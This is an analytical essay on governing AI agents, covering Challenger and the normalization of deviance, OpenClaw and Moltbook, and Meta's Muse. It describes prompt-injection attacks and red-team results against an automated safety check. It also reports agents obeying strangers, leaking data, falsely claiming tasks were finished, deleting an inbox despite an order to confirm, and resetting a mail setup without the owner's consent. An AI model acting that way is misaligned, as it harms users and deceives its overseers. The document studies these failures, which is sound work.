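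However, an agent that books trips or answers mail does not count as high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, and no rules on how much one may spend before asking its user or who pays if it buys the wrong thing. Contract, consumer and payment law cover some of this. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties the Act places on users of AI systems. Free, open-source systems are also largely exempt unless they fall under the high-risk rules, the bans or the duty to inform people, which means much of the Act would not apply to OpenClaw's code.

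The amendment may help with supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, among the amendment's main changes. The Commission had proposed that the office supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with Dots. National regulators would then not each have to learn how the same agent works, but the office would still be enforcing a law that covers little of what the agent does.

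### Why these governments could act

In three of the cases, the authorities faced an identifiable company that needed something they controlled. Facebook's association needed licences and banks, the scooter companies needed to use the pavement, and OpenAI wanted to stay in the European market. An order has less effect on a developer that needs less from the authorities. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, whose makers had answered the regulator's questions by saying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the order could not withdraw the models that DeepSeek had also published for anyone to download.

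The scooters were easier to remove because few people depended on them, and Libra had no users. ChatGPT probably had far more users in Italy than scooters had in San Francisco, but the Garante's order still worked. The Garante asked for changes that OpenAI could make in weeks, so users only had to wait. Their dependence would have been a much bigger obstacle if the Garante had tried to ban ChatGPT permanently.

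The AI Act's drafters had no such company to deal with. They had to guess which products would matter, and in 2021 they guessed wrong about general-purpose models. A regulator looking at an existing scooter or chatbot has a great advantage over a legislator trying to describe one in advance, but can deal with only one product at a time. The Garante's order, for example, did not cover other companies' chatbots.

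These four cases show that early government action, like an early technology, can go wrong by being hard to correct. They can't show how often governments manage to act early, because governments did so in all four. San Francisco could double its scooter cap after six months of data, and Italian users had ChatGPT back in four weeks. The EU needed eight months to move the AI Act's deadlines. Nobody formally refused Diem, so there was no decision to revise when its design improved, and the people who might have sent money home more cheaply had no way of knowing what they had lost. Collingridge's advice to prefer choices whose mistakes are easy to correct applies to regulators as well as engineers.

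## The Challenger launches and how known risks become acceptable

In the early interventions, officials acted because something alarmed them, such as a thousand complaints about scooters or a leak of other people's chat titles. But people can know about a fault for years without becoming alarmed. The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched on 28 January 1986 with a type of rocket seal that engineers had been finding damaged since 1981. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

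The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for most of a decade. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called it the normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept a known departure from its safety standards. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the term to both the companies that make agents and the people who use them.

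### Damage on the earlier flights

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in sections, and two rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers assumed that the burning gas inside the booster would never damage either ring.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded about 1.3 mm of a rubber ring roughly 7 mm thick. Engineers blamed the putty that was supposed to shield the ring. In tests, they cut rubber away from rings and found that one would still seal with almost twice as much missing. This gave them a figure for tolerable damage, although the design had allowed for none. The next several flights came back without erosion. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

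Erosion came back in February 1984. Engineers found damaged seals after three of that year's five flights and most of the nine in 1985, and the damage was getting worse. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, soot blew past the first ring in two joints. On a flight that April, gas burned through one first ring and damaged the backup. NASA then put the boosters under a "launch constraint", its term for a problem serious enough to justify stopping a launch. Thiokol began working on a better joint that summer, but the manager in charge of the boosters waived the constraint before each remaining flight that year.

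### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to drop to around 20°F (−7°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber seals too stiff to close the gap in time. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone. Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the January 1985 flight.

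NASA's managers disputed the evidence for a link with cold because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damage and left out the many warm flights without it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later counted the damage on all flights, looking only at the kind of joint that failed. Every launch below 61°F had damaged at least one ring, compared with four of the 21 warmer launches. The engineers had the information they needed to make their case, but they did not arrange it to show the pattern.

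Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. NASA's booster managers accepted the new advice and did not tell their superiors about the dispute.

### Vaughan's explanation

The presidential commission's report suggested that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan expected to find the same, because she was looking for an example of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that this theory failed in the 13th month of her research, when she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules.

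Commission members were furious that a manager had "waived" a launch constraint, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. But at NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and made an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster paperwork. Vaughan found the same words in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA procedure from 1981 required engineers to decide, for every part, whether the danger that remained after their precautions was acceptable.

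She explains the launches by three factors working together. One is what she calls the production of culture, meaning that the engineers and managers who dealt with the boosters gradually created a norm about how much damage was safe. Time after time, they found damage, recorded it as a possible danger, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. A safe return turned that judgment into a precedent, which made slightly worse damage easier to accept next time. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written many of these earlier assessments.

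The culture of production explains why the group kept going. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and judged the shuttle by its efficiency, so the agency promised more and more flights. Engineers are also trained to expect tight budgets and to compromise between cost, schedule and safety. One manager told Vaughan he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

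Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody else stepped in. An organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody is trying to conceal it. At the lowest level of NASA's launch review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the time the issue reached the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the doubts. Outside safety panels visited only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

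NASA's managers believed that they were following the rules, whereas Uber's executives knew which rules they were breaking when they entered San Francisco and expected to change them. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that deterring people with punishment assumes that they weigh the consequences of breaking a rule. A government fine may deter a company like Uber, but it has little effect on people who think they are already complying.

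### Culture or power

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." The sociologist Charles Perrow objected on similar grounds. In *Normal accidents*, Perrow (1999) accepts that the engineers presented their data badly, but he sees the telephone conference as a plain exercise of power. Engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and their superiors overruled them. He thinks "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power", including who set the production targets and could make others meet them.

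Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, is mostly persuaded by Vaughan but finds a gap in her reasoning. Vaughan shows that people followed the rules and infers that they did nothing wrong, but people can also use rules to hide wrongdoing. He adds that she had less evidence about Thiokol than about NASA, so Thiokol's engineers may have been more worried before January 1986 than the records suggest. Thiokol was a contractor advising its customer, and it voiced its concerns about the cold only after NASA had asked.

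Vaughan's partial answer about the evidence is that, of the 15 working engineers who took part in the conference, the commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the division between engineers and managers look sharper than it was. The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same failure. Vaughan's is convincing for 1981 to 1985, when engineers and managers largely agreed, but Perrow's better fits the evening before the launch, when they no longer agreed and the managers' opinion prevailed.

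The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation. By then NASA had redesigned the joints and replaced most of its senior managers, but insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* points out that parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so neither eroded rings nor falling foam stood out as a sign of danger.

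### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that one flight does not affect the next. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. The highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce 24 safe flights only 5% of the time:

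(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

The record was therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 11.7%, or about one disaster in every eight or nine flights. Feynman reported that NASA's management put the risk at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was still 79%, so those flights did almost nothing to settle the disagreement. Supporting the managers' figure at the same level of confidence would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two, or 1.5%.

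The 11.7% upper limit on the risk was too low for that morning. The formula assumes that the next flight will be like the previous ones, and no shuttle had ever launched in such cold. It also counts a flight as a success even if a ring burned through. The damaged rings gave engineers more information about the risk than the number of safe returns did.

An AI agent can build up a much longer record. By the same formula, a million tasks without a failure would put the failure rate at no more than about three in a million, which is good evidence that the next ordinary task will go well. But the record doesn't show how much harm a failure would do. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would still allow 300 failures a day, which could be misdated calendar entries or emptied bank accounts.

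A million tasks run by one version of one model also share that model's flaws, so they are not a million independent trials. If the model misreads a new kind of payment page, thousands of users could lose money on the same afternoon, even if every task it completed before the page existed counted as a success. Insurers have the same problem with earthquakes, because they can learn little from many quiet years in one city about how many houses will fall at once.

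Malicious failures are even harder to estimate from experience, because an attacker chooses when and how to strike. The main worry for agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm. The testers tried 72 such attacks ten times each on Claude models with an automated safety check switched on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

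With 720 independent trials, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.4% for attacks of this kind. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten attempts at each attack would always have the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the limit rises to about 4%. The testers had also refined their attacks against an older Claude model. Someone who can practise on the current one might find an attack that works, and could then use it against every user.

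### From NASA to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies are prone to the same drift as NASA. It compares Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. It draws four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, then looks for them in AI development.

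| Mechanism | In the disasters | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | At NASA, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it unsafe | Companies race each other, so tests that might hold up a release are unwelcome |
| False assurance from past success | Every shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
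| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, operators dealt with small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Outsiders can confirm the last row most easily because the companies publish their safety policies. The evidence for the other rows is thinner. Barkett and colleagues rely partly on researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. People who resign in protest are valuable witnesses, but they are not a representative sample of staff. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and nobody outside the AI companies has anything comparable.

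Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that a company which keeps rewriting its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience, and that current evidence can't show which. They propose examining when the changes occur. Relaxing rules soon after a competitor releases something suggests normalization, while making changes after new safety findings suggests learning. The published versions of these policies would make the comparison possible, but Barkett and colleagues leave it for later research.

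Security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He considers a language model an unreliable part of any system because it doesn't follow instructions consistently and an attacker can manipulate it. A careful designer would therefore put controls outside the model. Rehberger sees companies doing the opposite, letting a model's output trigger serious actions and dropping human checks because nothing went wrong last time. He argues that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

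According to a summary on daily.dev, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge weaknesses such as prompt injection but continue to release products that have them. NASA had also documented the O-ring problem and kept flying, so this is a closer parallel than anything about the companies' internal culture. The parallel doesn't show that the companies are wrong to release the products. An agent that can only read a user's calendar may be worth having despite these weaknesses, but one that can also move money is much harder to justify.

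### Users who stop checking

Users can catch an agent's mistakes themselves if it asks permission before acting. The best measurements of how often users skip this check are for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, which originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

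That looks like the same drift as at NASA, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show how much any one person changed. All the users compared had joined within the previous few months, so anyone who had already reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

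Six months later, Anthropic published a less reassuring experiment as part of its case for changing the product. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to around 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests. The command never ran, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But having less to lose would not by itself explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

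Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands and let through the other 116. By Anthropic's numbers, this is a clear improvement on a human who clicks "yes" 97% of the time. In August 2026 the company made the check the default for Claude Code on most of its paid plans, so that the software approves routine actions and stops risky ones. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

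Experience doesn't always lead people to hand over more control. A different Anthropic study, of Claude users more broadly, found that experienced users were less likely to give Claude full autonomy and more likely to refine its answers step by step, gentic.news reported. Programmers may be a special case, because they can run a program to see whether it works. Someone whose agent has negotiated a phone contract can't check as quickly whether it got a good deal.

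### Limits of the comparison

Vaughan's theory is about an organization with a budget, a hierarchy and colleagues who write down what they have agreed to accept. Millions of people clicking "approve" on their phones have none of these. A closer model may be the 1994 shooting down of two American helicopters by American fighter jets over northern Iraq, a case Perrow takes from Scott Snook's study. During three years of safe daily flights, pilots, radar controllers and helicopter crews had each adapted the written procedures to suit their own work. Each change was reasonable, but together they left nobody able to recognize the helicopters. Snook called this practical drift. Something similar could happen if users, agent makers, shops and banks each dropped a check, assuming another was still doing it.

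Deviance also requires a standard. NASA had one, since the design allowed no damage to the O-rings. Nobody has agreed on how often a personal agent may send an email to the wrong person, and Barkett and colleagues note that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. Rehberger's argument is stronger here because he can measure vendors against a long-standing principle of computer security, that a program should check untrusted input before acting on it.

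The disasters also make this drift look like a better predictor of failure than it is. Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that had ended badly and that investigators had therefore documented exhaustively. They state that these cases can't show how often such drift leads to failure. Vaughan's research shows that NASA used its "acceptable risk" procedure for the whole shuttle, and that more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters for the consequences of a failure. Engineers accepted known flaws in many components that never caused an accident. An outsider who learned in 1985 that NASA was flying with known faults would have been right to worry, but could not have concluded that the O-rings in particular would fail.

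Growing trust may also be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times staff had to intervene in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is sensible to check a tool less because it makes fewer mistakes. The testers who let dangerous commands through had no such reason, since the agent had not improved between the first request and the fiftieth. Trust is more justified when people have looked for errors and counted them than when they know only that nothing terrible has happened.

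### The missing alarm

Governments usually act on a technology when something alarms them, but normalization can leave people unalarmed by a danger that still exists. The people closest to the O-rings saw the most evidence of damage and became the least worried by it, so they had nothing urgent to report. A regulator that relies on a company to judge what is serious will hear nothing for the same reason. Anthropic's automated check records every dangerous action it stops. That record is the same kind of evidence that NASA had in its damaged rings, but Anthropic decides how much of it to publish.

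The timing is especially awkward for consumer products because quiet months lead people both to stop checking an agent and to rely on it, so the product becomes harder to change as alarm fades. Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm. OpenClaw's security failures in early 2026 were a test of whether they would. If people get used to small incidents, it takes a bigger one to provoke a response.

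NASA grounded the shuttle only after seven people died. It then took 32 months to resume flights and redesigned the joint, a job that Thiokol had begun the summer before the accident. NASA already had a formal trigger for stopping earlier. The launch constraint of 1985 was meant for this kind of problem, but the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it himself.

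## OpenClaw and Moltbook: an agent spread by its users

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote the first code for what became OpenClaw on 25 November 2025. His weekend project was an assistant that he could text from WhatsApp or Telegram and that would carry out tasks on his computer. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, dates its surge in popularity to late January 2026. By mid-February, about 600 people had contributed code, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), and OpenAI had hired Steinberger.

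The project changed its name twice in those weeks. According to the United Nations University article *The Lobster in the Machine*, Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot after pressure over a trademark, and finally OpenClaw. The pressure came from Anthropic, because "Clawd" sounds like the name of its model Claude. In *OpenClaw*, the newsletter catalaize dates the last change to 30 January.

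### What it could do, and why nobody had to approve it

OpenClaw connects a separate language model, chosen by the user, to the user's messaging apps, files, browser and command line. It keeps notes from one session to the next, and every 30 minutes it prompts the model to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. By default, OpenClaw running on a personal computer can reach every file, stored credential and service on it. People used it to clear their inboxes, reserve tables and check in for flights.

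Steinberger released the code under the open-source MIT licence. In early 2026, users downloaded it from GitHub and linked it to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. GitHub and the model companies supplied general services, and users did not need their approval to use them this way. Apple and Google had nothing to review until the phone apps came out in June.

Installing OpenClaw took some technical skill at first, which kept many people away. In China, where users nicknamed the agent "Lobster", Tencent, Alibaba and several start-ups soon offered versions that anyone could install with one click. Tencent also held a free setup session in Shenzhen that drew people ranging from children to retirees, as reported in The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*.

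### How many people used it

Most published figures for OpenClaw and its offshoots do not count people. Willison recorded 196,000 GitHub stars less than three months after the project's first code. Starring a project bookmarks it but doesn't install it, and people can install it without starring it, so the number mainly measures attention among programmers.

In July the foundation that now runs OpenClaw announced that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week, but it didn't define a claw. The figure doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw, because one person can create many agents and abandon most of them the same day. The foundation also said that nearly 30,000 people had signed up for OpenClaw events in 16 countries, but most users of any software never attend events about it.

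The gap was widest at Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an AI agent write all the code. Within a week Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, which discussed morality and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, called Moltbook "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent".

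The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. An official who took the headline number of agents as the number of people involved would have overestimated it by a factor of 88. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that a simple script could register millions of agents, and that Moltbook could not tell whether a post came from an AI or a person posing as one. Registrations reached 2.8 million by late February, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) found about 185,000 agents that had been active.

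### OpenAI hired the programmer

OpenAI hired Steinberger but did not buy OpenClaw. He wrote on his website that the project would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the same arrangement on 15 February and promised continued support. Some later commentary calls this an acquisition, but neither man described a sale. The code was already free for anyone to use, including OpenAI.

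Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and that Mark Zuckerberg had also approached him. Steinberger wrote that he had spent 13 years building one company and did not want to build another.

The hiring still gave OpenAI influence over OpenClaw, an independent project that competes with Dots, an agent OpenAI sells. Steinberger continues to make the important technical decisions at OpenClaw while leading an OpenAI team called Claw Labs, which works on improvements for both. OpenAI is also a major donor to the foundation, though the University of Michigan gives more.

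### Leaks, bad extensions and deleted mail

Anyone who knew where to look could access Moltbook's database, which contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. These keys gave access to Moltbook accounts, but some of the private messages also contained keys to paid OpenAI services. An outsider could also rewrite posts that thousands of agents would then read. Schlicht's team fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

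Some OpenClaw users also left their agents' control panels exposed to the internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds that anyone could reach, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Through an exposed panel, an intruder could read months of private conversations and take every password the agent used. In a separate attack, someone tampered with an update to Cline, a coding assistant, and the update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

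Extensions were another weak point. Users can add abilities by downloading "skills" from ClawHub, a public store, and O'Reilly demonstrated how easily a harmful skill could spread. Thailand's national computer emergency team reported fake installers on GitHub and messages urging people to install dangerous add-ons (ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users*).

Some of the damage involved no attacker. In February, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Another user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage.

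These incidents were widely reported, and security specialists were alarmed from the beginning, so the slow normalization of deviance at NASA is a poor comparison. Many users heard the warnings and installed the agent anyway. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, thought many of them were running it on their laptops without isolating it.

### Two weeks of trying to break the agents

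That same month, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested OpenClaw in a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, each with its own storage and access to email and a group chat. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as adversaries.

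The researchers recorded at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so after asking the researcher to confirm twice, it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail. Its owner had not agreed to any of this, and the agent had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

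The experiment made failure more likely than it would be for a careful user. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines, which is not OpenClaw's default, and let strangers talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. They aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. However, a person who connects an agent to an email account also lets strangers send it messages.

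The study also had a less alarming finding: the agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to, and kept asking for instructions. Getting one to check its email and reply when appropriate took several days of corrections, because it kept answering messages it had already answered. In early 2026, agents obeying the wrong person were a more immediate danger than agents acting on their own initiative.

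### Who intervened, and with what power

Anthropic acted first, by sending Steinberger a letter based on trademark law. According to *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026), Anthropic gave him days to rename the project and would not let the old web addresses redirect to the new ones. De Mooy presents the letter as a failed attempt to contain a risky system, but a trademark only gives its owner a say over the name, and the name did change. Anthropic had more power as one of the companies supplying the models, because it could set conditions on their use.

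Security agencies could only advise users, and such advice mostly reaches people who are already careful. ThaiCERT told users to keep control panels off the public internet, isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and turn off automatic updates for extensions. On 11 March, a vulnerability database under China's industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which included installing only official updates and giving the agent as little access as possible (Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)).

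Data protection authorities had a different difficulty, because each OpenClaw user runs a separate copy and the GDPR does not apply to what people do for purely personal purposes. Italy's regulator could issue an order to OpenAI because OpenAI ran ChatGPT. Moltbook would also have been easier to act against than OpenClaw, because its operator held other people's email addresses.

The Chinese government had real power over some users because it employed them. In early March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, states that some staff were forbidden to install it, even on personal phones that used the office network, while others needed approval first. Several recipients had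 to report existing installations for checking and possible removal. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes that the central bank also issued a warning about AI in finance.

Local governments were promoting the same software that month. Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan on 7 March offering subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) per project, and a district of Wuxi followed two days later with up to 5 million (Caixin, *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw*, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts that had issued drafts within a week, most of them offering free help with installation. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the city was also deploying a "Government Lobster" as a digital employee, on a network with existing security controls.

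Beijing was protecting official data while the districts were competing for start-ups, so these policies are less contradictory than they look. The notices came about six weeks after the surge, which is fast for any government, and they probably reduced use in state offices. They did not restrict the consumer market, where Tencent and others continued to offer their versions.

Changes to the software itself came from its maintainers. They arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code, to help make ClawHub's extensions safer. OpenAI provided a security tool, and Tencent assigned full-time staff to the project. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, approval controls and a record of the agent's actions (Franzen, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*). The criticism of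 early 2026 probably contributed to these changes, as did the wish to attract businesses, which tend to insist on such controls.

### Harms between agents

De Mooy uses Moltbook to argue that regulators examine AI systems one at a time, while some harms come from interactions among many systems. Her examples include malicious agents on ClawHub that recruited others into cryptocurrency scams. She also cites a Stanford study in which models competing for attention produced more disinformation despite instructions to be truthful. She argues that testing each agent separately would not have revealed these problems. She wants developers to disclose which models' outputs they train on, and wants regulators to monitor AI systems collectively, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

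Wiz traced the leak, the best-documented harm at Moltbook, to one missing database setting, a common mistake on websites of every kind. Limits on registration would have prevented the inflated numbers. Fraud committed through an agent is already illegal, and data protection law already requires a website to secure its users' email addresses. De Mooy's main proposals would not have caught the database error, because they concern how models come to resemble one another.

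Moltbook is also weak evidence that agents influenced each other much. De Mooy accepts Jing Wang's analysis, which found that 93% of posts got no reply and that agents barely adapted to one another. She expects this to change once agents have lasting memory, which she says those on Moltbook lacked. But she also describes OpenClaw as the software underlying Moltbook, and OpenClaw already kept notes between sessions. Garcia and colleagues did find that activity on Moltbook followed many of the same statistical patterns as activity on human forums, but people directed so many of the agents that it is hard to know how much of this came from the agents themselves.

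A narrower version of her argument holds up. Even on a perfectly secured Moltbook, a prompt injection in one post could still pass from agent to agent. *Agents of Chaos* reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another in a group chat. Existing law can deal with the author of such a post if someone can find them. Responsibility is much less clear when the agents belong to hundreds of people and no one intended any harm. Ordinary security practice and existing law would have covered most of what went wrong in early 2026, but they may cover less of it as agents begin to interact regularly.

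### What can still be controlled

Public interest in OpenClaw had fallen far below its March peak by the end of August, but the project kept growing. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) that 933 people contributed to version 2.0, 569 of them for the first time. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Nvidia distributes its own version, and Microsoft has built a workplace agent called Scout on OpenClaw's code. Businesses are becoming dependent on the software, and they will find it harder to give up than hobbyists who tried it for a weekend.

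Nobody can recall the code, but most people still rely on some company to obtain the agent, run it or extend it.

Model providers have the most control over OpenClaw, because it can't work without a model. A provider can close an account or refuse certain kinds of use. But OpenClaw works with models from several American and Chinese companies, so a user rejected by one provider can switch to another. Version 2.0 also looks for models stored on the user's computer, which no provider can cut off.

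ClawHub can remove a harmful extension from its store, which stops new downloads but does not necessarily delete copies already installed. GitHub could take down the official code, but thousands of copies would survive elsewhere. Their owners would have more trouble getting security fixes, so a takedown might leave existing users less safe. The cloud companies that run OpenClaw for customers can set limits on it, and they are easy for a regulator to find.

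Apple and Google can remove the phone apps, but users could still text their agents through WhatsApp or Telegram. The owners of those services are therefore another possible point of control.

Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes the period when volunteers ran OpenClaw. An official would have had trouble knowing whom to call then. Since July, a foundation, an American non-profit with paid staff, has been responsible for the project and has decided what the official version allows by default. Most users probably keep the default settings, so a safer default would protect far more people than a warning. In this respect, OpenClaw became easier to influence as it grew, the opposite of what Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

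All these controls are weakest against people who can keep a private copy, run a local model and write their own extensions. Such people are a small minority of users, but they include those most able to misuse the agent deliberately.

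## Meta's Muse: a launch regulators saw coming

Meta runs Muse itself, so regulators know whom to ask about it, which was not true of OpenClaw in its first months. Meta also told British regulators in advance that Muse was coming. They had been studying personal agents for about a year by then, and they talked with the company for several weeks. Muse launched in Britain on 24 November 2026 and did not need their approval.

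### What Meta launched

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the announcement of the American launch on 8 September, describes the agent as "secure, private" and built for everyone. A user can connect email and other accounts, then describe a task. According to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026), Muse makes a plan, works through it and lets the user review the result before it acts. Most tasks are free, and heavy users can pay for a subscription.

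The link to WhatsApp gives Meta an advantage that few competitors have. More than three billion people use WhatsApp each month, and they can write to Muse in the app they already use to write to their families. Meta also makes Muse Spark, the model behind the agent, so it controls the model, the agent and one of the main ways of reaching it.

Meta says each agent runs on virtual machines rather than on the user's phone or laptop. This is safer than running OpenClaw on a personal computer with its default settings, but isolation protects only what is outside the virtual machine. If Muse followed a hidden instruction in an email, it could still misuse the mailbox the user had connected. The main protection in that case is asking the user for approval, but people may become less careful after many requests, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

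Muse had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November, according to Ingham (2026), *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. That is just under 4% of the adults in those countries, two months after the launch. The figure may include many people who tried the agent only once, and it doesn't measure how many give it regular tasks. Still, it shows how quickly a free agent can spread when a company with billions of existing customers offers it.

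### A year of preparation in Britain

Four British regulators together oversee most of what a personal agent does. The Information Commission, still usually called the ICO, enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no enforcement powers of its own.

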